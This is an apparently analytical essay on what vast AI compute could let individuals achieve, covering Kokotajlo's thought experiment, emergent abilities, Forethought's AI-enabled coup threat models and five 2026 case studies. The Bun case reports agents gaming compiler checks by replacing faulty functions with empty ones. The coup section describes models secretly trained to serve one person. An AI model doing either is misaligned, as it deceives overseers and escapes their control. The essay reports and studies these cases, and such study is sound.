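Kokotajlo rounded some of these totals freely, but a factor of three hardly matters here. He gave a 90% chance that the fairy's gift would lead to transformative AI within five years. By "transformative" he meant that it would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He would have said 99% if he hadn't allowed for his own possible mistakes. After hearing objections, he lowered his estimate from 90% to 80%.

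His confidence came partly from having five very different projects. If each had only a 50% chance and they failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 97%. But they might all fail for the same reason, for example if nobody in 2020 knew enough to make any of them work.

### What would the operations achieve?

One reviewer of the essay complained that its examples describe inputs and leave readers to imagine the results. Nobody knows whether fifty thousand generations of evolution would be enough for Amp, which might need fifty or fifty billion. The reviewer also pointed out that GPT-3's training budget would have covered a smaller version of the same search, with about 1,600 generations, and that nobody had tried it.

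Kokotajlo replied that he could have said more about outcomes, for instance by arguing that a program much larger than AlphaStar should master every game because AlphaStar had mastered StarCraft. He had run out of space and was wary of publishing persuasive designs for powerful AI. His reply is only partly convincing. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human StarCraft players, but it could replay the game millions of times, with a clear winner each time, which isn't possible when running a company or developing a drug.

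A commenter noticed that the operation count for Amp's evolution includes only one token for each call to the model. If each call produced 1,000 tokens, at the usual two operations per parameter per token, the search would take 5 × 10^37 operations, 500 times the whole budget. Amp's model would also need over 300 times as many training tokens as Epoch AI estimates there are in all usable public text, so most of its training data would have to come from video and audio.

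Another commenter tried Neuromorph's reasoning on a much smaller brain. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. At 1.2 million operations per neuron per second, which is Kokotajlo's own figure, simulating a day in the life of 10,000 worms takes:

302 × 86,400 × 1,200,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations

The commenter put the cost at about $3. But nobody seemed to have produced a convincing simulated worm, so scientists apparently lacked the knowledge to make one.

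Kokotajlo answered that Neuromorph needn't copy any particular brain, only produce something that works, and that perhaps nobody had searched for a merely competent worm in this way. He also suggested that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because genes could specify each of a worm's 302 neurons separately but can't do so for the billions in a human brain. The commenter replied that a worm a hundred times harder to simulate would still cost only $300, and that projects like this have many difficulties that people discover only by trying.

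Later research supports the commenter. In October 2024 a large scientific collaboration published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation that runs on a laptop and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. Biologists had mapped the worm's connections by 1986, but that map didn't show how strong each connection was or, in most cases, whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron. The fly researchers could use microscope images to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. Better data made the fly simulation possible, although the simulated fly doesn't learn and is a long way from a working animal.

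Skunkworks has a similar weakness. A commenter who worked in aerospace wrote that many of his problems were limited by a lack of good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes in a tank in zero gravity. If the simulation is wrong, a search through a million designs may select the one that benefits most from the errors.

Engineers can sometimes get around this by varying whatever they don't know. OpenAI trained a robot hand called Dactyl entirely in simulation, changing friction, weights and other settings at random, and the skill carried over to a real hand. This works if the true values lie within the range tried, but not if the simulation leaves out an effect altogether. Kokotajlo later accepted that Skunkworks and Neuromorph were the less plausible projects and that they added only a little to his estimate. People could have made similar promises about both in earlier decades.

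### Could anyone supply the energy?

One commenter calculated that 10^35 operations would take 10,000 times the yearly electricity production of the United States, even on computers that had reached the physical limit on efficiency. This looks far too high. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. If every operation erased a thousand bits, 10^35 operations at this limit would use about 2% of a year's American electricity.

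The objection is sound for real chips. The best ones now perform roughly 10^13 operations per joule, and only with very low-precision numbers. At that rate, a single project of 10^35 operations would use as much electricity as the world generates in about 90 years.

According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current approach, and about a millionfold if it came close to Landauer's limit. With a millionfold improvement in efficiency, a large nuclear reactor could supply the project's energy in about four months. Better software could reduce the arithmetic needed for the same results by another twelve orders of magnitude or more. Someone might therefore one day have the equivalent of the fairy's gift, but much of it would come from new ideas, which the thought experiment rules out.

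Kokotajlo wrote the essay to help estimate when advanced AI will arrive. He used the fairy to ask how much compute would be enough before asking who could get it, and never claimed that anyone would soon have 10^35 operations available.

### From a trillionfold to a millionfold

*Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, by Adam Shimi and colleagues, questioned whether examples that need a trillion times more compute show anything about smaller increases. Proof that a project is possible with a trillion dollars is not, by itself, a reason to think a million would be enough.

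Kokotajlo replied with an argument about probability. Suppose you have no idea how many orders of magnitude more compute transformative AI would take, so you spread your probability from one to twenty. If you then become convinced that twelve would almost certainly be enough, you have to move nearly all the probability you had placed above twelve to lower numbers. Unless you have a reason to put it all between seven and twelve, some should go to six or fewer.

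In the discussion of the review, a commenter gave a counterexample with two coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 becomes impossible and the chance of scoring 2 rises to 50%, but the chance of scoring 1 is still 50%. In the same way, evidence that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough might raise the chance that nine would be enough without affecting the chance for five.

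Examples of what twelve orders of magnitude more compute could do are relevant to whether five would be enough if current methods keep improving with size, but they are weak evidence if five would be enough only because of some lucky combination of methods. The commenter came to think that the chance for small increases should rise somewhat, but less than proportionally. Kokotajlo thought that someone who gave a trillionfold increase an 80% chance of being enough should give a billionfold increase at least 50% and a millionfold increase perhaps 25%.

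A millionfold increase over the largest projects of 2020 is 10^29 operations, which would take a zettaflop machine a little over three years. So even the inventor of the thought experiment, using his own rough numbers, gave at most modest odds that such a machine would lead to transformative AI with 2020's methods.

### What the years since 2021 show

The computing power used in the largest training runs has since grown by about three of the fairy's twelve orders of magnitude. On the estimates given earlier, training Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as many operations as training GPT-3. Over the same period, AI models went from writing short passages of plausible text to completing hours of programming work.

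That progress came from changes in methods as well as three orders of magnitude more compute. The estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier range from about twofold to tenfold per year or more. Over five years, those rates compound to 32-fold and 100,000-fold. Multiplied by the growth in compute, they are equivalent to a 54,000-fold to 170-million-fold increase in compute. We don't know how much of the improvement GPT-3's designers could have achieved with the extra chips alone.

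Kokotajlo's sketches resemble what companies went on to build. OmegaStar combined learning by trial and error with predicting text, and developers now train models in both ways, though mostly on mathematics and code instead of computer games. Amp resembles today's agents, which use tools and hand out parts of a job to other copies. The systems companies built needed far fewer than 10^35 operations, which suggests he overestimated the compute required, underestimated how much new methods would help, or both. They are also not yet transformative in his sense.

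GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute, which is the best evidence that compute isn't the only thing that matters. But the methods behind it had to be worth using at that scale, and companies found them by running many large experiments. The fairy's researchers could have run a trillion times more experiments, and would surely have discovered some things that real researchers found later. The rule that they have no new ideas simplifies the question, but it probably also makes a sudden gift of compute look less useful than it would be.

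### How a change in amount becomes a change in kind

During the First World War, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson calculated a six-hour weather forecast by hand. It took him about six weeks, and the answer was badly wrong. In 1950 a team of meteorologists used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate the weather 24 hours ahead, which took about 24 hours. A computer ten times slower could have done the same arithmetic, but it would have finished too late to forecast the next day's weather.

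ENIAC had reached a threshold set by the weather, because a forecast has to be ready before the weather it predicts. Other thresholds depend on competitors, as when a steadily improving chess program first beats the world champion, or on prices, as when a machine becomes cheaper than the worker who does the same job. In all these cases, a smooth rise in performance suddenly changes what people can do.

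Some researchers think that AI models also gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and calls them emergent because nobody could predict them by extending the trend from the smaller models. On an arithmetic test that included three-digit sums, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply.

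In another test, a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, and OpenAI's researchers had suggested that GPT-3's basic design might be to blame. Then Google trained PaLM, a model of broadly similar design, with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and it did better than chance. So it would have been wrong to conclude from GPT-3 that more compute couldn't help with this task.

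Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score answers. Arithmetic tests usually count an answer as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an n-digit answer right with probability p^n.

| Chance of getting each digit right | All of 5 digits right | All of 20 digits right |
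|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The first column could rise steadily with compute while the last stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. Across a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods that give no credit for near misses. They even produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

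Later work shows that the scoring can't explain every jump. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and compared them at the same loss. On several tests, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. This happened even with scores that give partial credit. Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained small models from different random starting points. On some tasks, the models split into those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't, and larger models were more likely to have learned it. An average over many such runs would rise smoothly with model size and hide this split.

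It makes little practical difference to the owner of a huge computer whether a jump in ability comes from the model or from the scoring, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program that almost compiles doesn't run. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that many jumps have smooth causes, but the resulting abilities are still new to the person using them.

The dispute matters more for prediction, because if every new ability had a smooth measure behind it, the owner could test small models and work out what a million times more compute would bring. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4 when it predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. But it had to leave out the hardest problems, and it reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training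 on a task to reveal early signs of an ability that hadn't yet appeared. In some cases they could tell whether a model trained with up to four times more compute would have it. Both results cover far less than a millionfold increase, so nobody can say with confidence which abilities an increase that large would bring.

### Vinge's amplified individual

The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already imagined what so much computing power might do for one person. In his novella "True Names" (1981), hackers meet in a shared virtual world and hide their real identities, because anyone who learns who they are can threaten them physically. Two of them seize a large part of the world's computers to fight an enemy. Briefly, they can follow communications and financial transfers everywhere at once and are more powerful than any government.

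Much of this power comes from access. The computers that the hackers take over are already connected to banks, satellites and weapons, whereas a zettaflop machine in a warehouse gives its owner no control over anyone else's property. The enemy better illustrates the effect of raw computing power. It turns out to be an abandoned government program that at first answers messages only after long delays because it lacks the processing power to hold a conversation. With more hardware, the same program nearly takes over the world.

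In a 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought it might come from improving people as well as from building machines. He called improving people "intelligence amplification" and noted that it was already happening. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

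He saw a danger in this too. Humans evolved to compete, sometimes to the death, so a person with superhuman abilities might be more dangerous than a machine designed from scratch to be kind.

In the same essay, Vinge distinguished between a mind that is faster than a human's and one that is better. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The same doubt applies to a million copies of Claude, which provide more thinking of the same quality. However, a dog can't write down what it has learned, check a proof or train a more intelligent successor, whereas software can do at least some of these things. More thinking of the same quality could therefore lead to better thinking.

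Chess provides a small test of how far computers can amplify a person's ability. Vinge suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter tournaments. At an open event of this kind in 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters, because they were so good at deciding which program to trust and what to examine next. More computing power made skilled people more effective for a while, but it has since made chess programs so strong that a human partner adds very little.

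### Doing without other people

If AI systems could do most jobs without a skilled person, the owner of enough of them might no longer need employees, allies or supporters. This would be a new kind of power, because even dictators have always needed help. The philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that a ruler might force his subjects to obey, but must still win over the guards who enforce his orders.

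A person who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the country running, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), a report published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and if they obeyed one person, that person would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse.

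Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him, and the hidden loyalty could spread as governments and armies adopted the models. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, hacking and designing weapons. Computing power matters most in this last case, because the group could run millions of copies of a model that nobody else has.

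The argument assumes that AI models will do what their user wants. Hotz takes this for granted when he imagines 50,000 people's worth of Claudes "all aligned with you", but commercial models refuse some requests, and developers can't yet guarantee what a model will do. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups. That would restrain someone who rents a model from a company, but it would be less effective against someone who owns the hardware, because they could retrain an open-weight model to refuse less.

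Competition is another obstacle. Hotz wants ordinary people to own large computers, and if they did, a would-be dictator would face banks, armies and neighbours with similar machines and AI workforces of their own. This is a good argument if compute is spread widely, and Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing access to powerful AI among several groups. It is less reassuring if some kinds of attack are much easier than defence, because more owners would then mean more possible attackers.

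A person could also stop needing others without breaking any law. Political scientists have long debated whether governments that live on oil revenue answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. If depending less on taxes does make governments less accountable, owners of large AI workforces might similarly come to ignore everyone else. The comparison is loose, however, because a private owner has no army and remains subject to tax and law.

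All of this also requires AI that can replace people across most kinds of work, and current systems can't. Teams of agents still struggle with plans whose steps depend on each other, and governments and armies rely on such plans.

Even a perfectly capable and obedient AI workforce would need electricity, replacement parts and a secure building. If a zettaflop machine took two nuclear reactors to power, its owner would depend on the people who run them. Davidson and colleagues expect robots to take over physical work eventually. Until then, a private owner might not need programmers, analysts or lawyers, but would still need a power company.

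## What have individuals achieved with large amounts of AI computing?

Hotz doesn't have his zettaflop machine yet, so the closest evidence comes from people who used more AI computing than individuals normally do, or who got unusual results from a modest amount. Five cases from 2026 are described in enough detail to compare. Two people had teams of agents write large programs, one set a record on a test of visual puzzles, one got a chatbot to prove a mathematical conjecture, and one retrained an old language model for $73.

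In each case, we can ask whether the person could have done the work alone with more time, and whether a small team could have done it before. It also matters how much of the result came from compute, from a better model, and from the person's own skill or connections.

### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

Bun is a program that developers use to run JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version alone in a year, in a programming language called Zig. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and their mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. In another language, Rust, the compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program ever runs. (A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor.)

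*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate all of Bun's Zig code, which had reached 535,496 lines by May 2026, into Rust in eleven days. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, which produced a guide for the agents to follow. He then ran a trial on three files before starting on all 1,448.

At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once in groups of four. In each group, one copy wrote or fixed code, two looked for faults in it, and the fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

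Sumner spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output and correcting the process. Early on, agents that shared a folder undid each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment.

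The agents took about two days to write the Rust code, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it worked at first. They then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. Most of the remaining time went into making the new program pass Bun's existing tests, which check Bun's behavior and so work regardless of the language it is written in. The roughly 60,000 tests include over a million individual checks. Sumner adopted the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of processor and operating system that Bun supports.

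The compute would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, his eleven days cut the labour roughly a hundredfold, but this leaves out the work that followed. The team has since fixed the 19 things the translation broke, and the code went through 11 rounds of security review. The new version also fixes 128 old bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster on Sumner's benchmarks.

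Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked this by searching his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and for much of the project he used Claude Fable 5 before its public release. He says at the top of his post that he is not an ordinary customer. He presumably didn't pay the $165,000 himself, and he has an interest in making his employer's product look good. But Bun's code and tests are public, so outsiders can check the main result. Paying customers can now use Fable 5 too, so the main obstacles to repeating the project are money and knowledge of Bun.

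### A compiler from sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project with much less supervision. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who also works at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the language C. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code, for three types of processor. It also passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

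The agents had no internet access, though the model had very likely seen the code of existing compilers in training. Carlini put most of his own effort into writing tests that the agents could use to check their progress. When they began to compile Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes, so the extra agents didn't help. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. If Linux then failed to run, the fault lay in the files that the new compiler had handled. This let each agent look for a different bug.

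The compiler is not a substitute for GCC, because its code is less efficient with every optimisation switched on than GCC's is with none. It also still relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini tried hard to remove these limitations, but new features kept breaking existing ones. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was impressed overall.

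One skilled programmer could have written such a compiler with enough time. In 2004 Fabrice Bellard showed that the Tiny C Compiler, which he largely wrote himself, could compile a slightly modified version of Linux. Carlini's agents achieved something similar in two weeks, for less than a programmer would have cost.

Carlini's case also gives some evidence that the model matters, because he had tried the same project with earlier ones. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini hasn't published the budgets of the earlier attempts, so more compute may also have helped, but a better model is the more likely explanation.

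### Twenty-nine attempts at each puzzle

Johan Land, an independent researcher, had no such connections. He worked on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it correctly to a new grid within two guesses.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 when the next best entry scored 54.2%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran the system on puzzles Land had never seen and announced the result in February 2026.

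Land used existing models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rather than training his own. His system sends each puzzle to them and collects up to 29 answers. In some attempts the models work from the puzzle as text, in some from a picture, and in others they write a program that transforms the grids. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then read all the answers, along with the reasoning behind them, and choose the two guesses.

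Land published detailed figures from his own run on 120 public puzzles, which contain 167 grids to solve and cost about $2,400 in total.

| Method of choosing | Grids solved, out of 167 |
|---|---|
| The two most common answers | 120 |
| The judges' choice among the answers | 127 |
| The judges' choice, with permission to combine answers | 128 |
| A perfect judge choosing among the answers | 144 |

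The judges therefore did slightly better than a vote, for 13% of the total cost. On one grid, 20 attempts gave one of two wrong answers and only one attempt was right, but the judges included the right answer in their guesses. They missed the right answer on 17 other grids where at least one attempt had found it. Picking out the right answer is again the problem in these cases, which make up almost half of the failures.

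On ARC Prize's hidden puzzles, GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher at $38.99 per puzzle, about twenty times the cost. The difference in useful compute was probably smaller, because many requests to OpenAI's servers failed and the system had to resend them. Land also improved the system through months of experiments. He compared nine ways of writing a grid as text, and found that detailed instructions on how to think made the models worse at the hardest puzzles.

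The headline score comes from a single run on 120 puzzles. Luck would typically move such a score by at most about four points, so it can't explain a lead of nearly 19 points. But Land notes that newer models soon came closer to his score at a fraction of the cost.

The people who tested the puzzles for ARC Prize did even better as a group. At least two of about 400 people solved each puzzle, though not necessarily the same two every time, and ARC Prize puts the human cost at $17 per puzzle. Land could presumably have solved many of the puzzles by hand. His achievement was getting a higher score with the AI companies' models than the companies' own entries did.

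### An amateur and an Erdős problem

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old who had never been to university, gave ChatGPT one of Erdős's unsolved problems. He didn't know that specialists had tried it and failed. According to *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, from Scientific American, he was trying out Erdős problems on an idle Monday afternoon. He used GPT-5.4 Pro through a subscription that an AI researcher had given him. A copy of the chat shows one prompt and a thinking time of 80 minutes and 17 seconds. It was posted in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a forum thread started by pr337h4m.

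The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another. The prime numbers are one example. Mathematicians measure such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in it. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that this total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest number in the set grows. In the best earlier result, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved an upper limit of about 1.399 instead of 1.

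In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain the new method in terms of random chains. A chain starts with a number, such as 12, and each step divides the current number by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime that goes into it. With the probabilities they use, the number after 12 is 6 in 28% of cases, 4 in 44% and 3 in 28%. The step repeats until the chain reaches 1.

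Every number in the chain divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The chances of the chain passing through each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. With suitable starting points, the chance of passing through a large number a is close to 1/(a log a), so Erdős's sum of 1/(a log a) over the set can't be much more than 1 either.

Price sent ChatGPT's proof to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who realised that it was important and told specialists. Lichtman told Scientific American that the text was "quite poor" and that it took an expert to understand it. He and the mathematician Terence Tao then shortened the proof. Barreto used software from the company Math, Inc. to translate it into Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer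 the field?* Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and four others then used the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and to give a shorter proof of one of Lichtman's earlier theorems.

Price almost certainly couldn't have found this proof alone without years of study. A small team of experts could have in principle, because the main formula was already familiar in related parts of mathematics. Tao thinks everyone who had worked on the problem started with the same unhelpful step. The model supplied the idea, and Price's computing budget and mathematical skill contributed very little. He helped by being willing to try and by knowing someone who could recognise a good answer.

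Specialists can use AI in this way too. For *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* (2026), a paper from November on the same kind of sum, the sole author used Claude Opus 5 to develop the proofs, write code and search the literature. The author then used further runs of the model to check the proofs for mistakes before reviewing the text. This check is weaker than using Lean, because copies of a model tend to miss the same errors.

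### GPT-2 for $73

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on 32 of Google's AI chips, which it rented for a week for about $43,000. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a model with a slightly higher combined score on 22 standard tests. He used eight Nvidia H100 chips for 3.04 hours, which cost about $73 (his account is quoted in Willison 2026).

The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold per year. The hourly rental price per chip fell from $8 to $3, which explains only a small part of the drop. The rest came from using about 220 times fewer chip-hours. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits faster chips, better software, better training methods and better data.

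Karpathy's own project, nanochat, shows how much can change without new hardware. In October 2025 it needed about 12 hours on the same kind of machine to pass GPT-2, according to Willison's *nanochat*. By February 2026 it needed only 2.76 hours, according to nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*. Better methods and data had cut the computing time by more than three quarters in under four months. Karpathy took many of the improvements from another public project, so this was only partly one person's work.

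A small team could have trained such a model in 2019, because OpenAI did. Karpathy could have done it himself then for $43,000. Now a student can afford to, although the resulting model is seven years out of date.

### How much did compute contribute?

The table puts the same questions to all five cases.

| Case | Cost of the AI work | Could the person have done it alone? | Could a small team have done it before? |
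|---|---|---|---|
| Bun in Rust | About $165,000 | Probably, in about three years | Yes, in about a year |
| C compiler | Just under $20,000 | Probably, with much more time | Yes |
| Visual puzzles | $39 per puzzle | Partly, by solving many of them by hand | Yes, with the same AI models |
| Erdős problem | One run on a subscription | Almost certainly not | Possibly, but experts had failed |
| Retraining GPT-2 | $73 | Yes, for about $43,000 | Yes, in 2019 |

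None of these people had anything close to the computing power Hotz wants. In the most expensive case, the agents that translated Bun wrote 690 million tokens in eleven days. A million copies of Claude, each writing 40 tokens per second, would write that many in 17 seconds. The project would still have taken far longer than that, because many of its steps had to happen in order.

The agents also read about 5.9 billion tokens of new text, as well as text the system had already processed and stored. If Fable 5 took as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3, reading and writing would have required about 1.4 × 10^21 operations. On the outside estimate given earlier, training Grok 4 took about 360,000 times as many. Even if Fable 5 needs ten times as much arithmetic as Kimi K3, Sumner's own use of compute was tiny compared with what AI companies use to train a frontier model. The same is true of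 Carlini and Price. All three benefited from vast amounts of compute, but a company had used most of it on training before they began.

Land's case is the best evidence that an individual's own spending on compute can help, since he used models that anyone could rent and still beat them all. But he also changed the method, and he never tested how 15 or 50 attempts per puzzle would have compared with 29. Each full run cost about $2,400, which was too much for a thorough comparison. None of the five people kept the model and the method fixed while increasing only the compute, so we can't infer from their results what ten or a thousand times more would have achieved.

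The person's skill mattered in four of the cases. Sumner had built Bun, and Carlini knew how to divide a task that 16 agents had failed at. Land found by experiment which instructions to leave out, and Karpathy is one of the best-known researchers in his field. Price is the exception, but once he had his proof, it needed skilled people.

### Faster, cheaper or new?

Sumner and Carlini mainly saved time, and Karpathy saved money. Other people had already shown that such work was possible. Land set a new record, but for AI systems rather than people.

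A large enough gain in speed can still change what people decide to do. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the translation, because they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features during that time. Without AI, he would have kept repairing the Zig version, and the translated program probably wouldn't exist, even though a few engineers could have written it.

Price's result has the best claim to be a new kind of achievement. He couldn't have produced it with any realistic amount of extra time, and it gave mathematicians a new theorem and method. It was also among the cheapest of the five. The mathematician Daniel Litt was more restrained, telling Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting". Even so, the case suggests that a better model can help an individual more than additional copies of a weaker one.

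### How often do such attempts fail?

People rarely publish their failures, so a collection of successes can't show how likely success is. Tao (2026) described this problem in January, three months before Price's proof. Someone who tries and fails to solve an open problem with an AI model has little reason to report it, and few people would share such a report. Tao pointed to a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records failures as well as successes. Its results suggested that AI tools solved only 1% or 2% of the Erdős problems people tried.

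With more than 600 problems open at the time, that rate would still produce between six and twelve solutions, mostly to the easier ones. It also makes a success like Price's less surprising, because someone who tried 50 problems with a 2% chance of solving each would have a 64% chance of solving at least one. Price had tried other problems before, and he and Barreto had already solved some. We don't know how many attempts they made in total, or how many other people tried and solved none.

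Counts of solved problems can mislead in other ways. Scientific American, as quoted by Human Progress, reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. In most cases, the tools helped by finding results in existing papers. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao has also warned that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody had seriously studied many of the easier ones.

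The other cases have the same weakness to different degrees. Sumner didn't expect his experiment to work and planned to give it about a week. If it had failed, he might never have written about it. Other programmers may have tried similar translations and given up without reporting it. We hear about Land's score because it beat all the other entries to set a record. Carlini's account is more useful in this respect because he reports what earlier models couldn't do and what his finished compiler still gets wrong.

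Companies run by one person are even harder to judge. Working alone, Maor Shlomo started Base44, a service that builds apps from written descriptions. He sold it to the website company Wix for about $80 million in June 2025, when it was about six months old and had eight employees. The price also depended on timing, marketing and what Wix wanted to buy, so it is weak evidence of how much of the work AI had done. Researchers can find out what a typical founder or programmer gains from AI only if they choose the participants before anyone knows who will succeed.

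## What limits a person who has more computing power than they can direct?

Havoc, a commenter in surprisetalk's thread about Hotz's post, argued that the bottleneck is the person rather than the computing power. Havoc doubted that a person gets 50,000 books' worth of value when a machine reads 50,000 books for them.

Reading speed is plausibly one limit. A million copies of Claude, each writing 40 tokens per second, would produce 24 billion tokens in ten minutes. Someone reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job would need about 600 years to read them all. The owner could ask for summaries instead, but would have to trust them.

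Besides reading, the owner has to choose the copies' tasks, explain them precisely enough, and judge the results. If the result is meant to change anything outside the computer, someone may also have to run experiments, raise money, get permission or find customers. These steps act like the sequential part of a job in Amdahl's law, because adding copies doesn't shorten them. An owner who takes five minutes to judge each result can judge 96 in an eight-hour day, whether the machine produces a thousand or a billion.

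### What happened when programmers wrote more code

Software companies record who wrote each change to a program and who checked it, so programming offers the best evidence of where work piles up.

An early trial suggested that checking AI's work could cancel out the whole benefit of using it. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They spent time reading the AI's suggestions and accepted fewer than half of them.

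METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though either result could be due to chance. METR also thought the new figures were unreliable, because many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones.

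*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the main version. The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

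Not all of this growth came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and removed company-wide trends by comparing these developers with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. They estimated that AI had raised output about 46% by April 2026. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though both probably understate a gain that grows with practice. The company placed no limit on spending on AI tools, so most companies should expect smaller gains.

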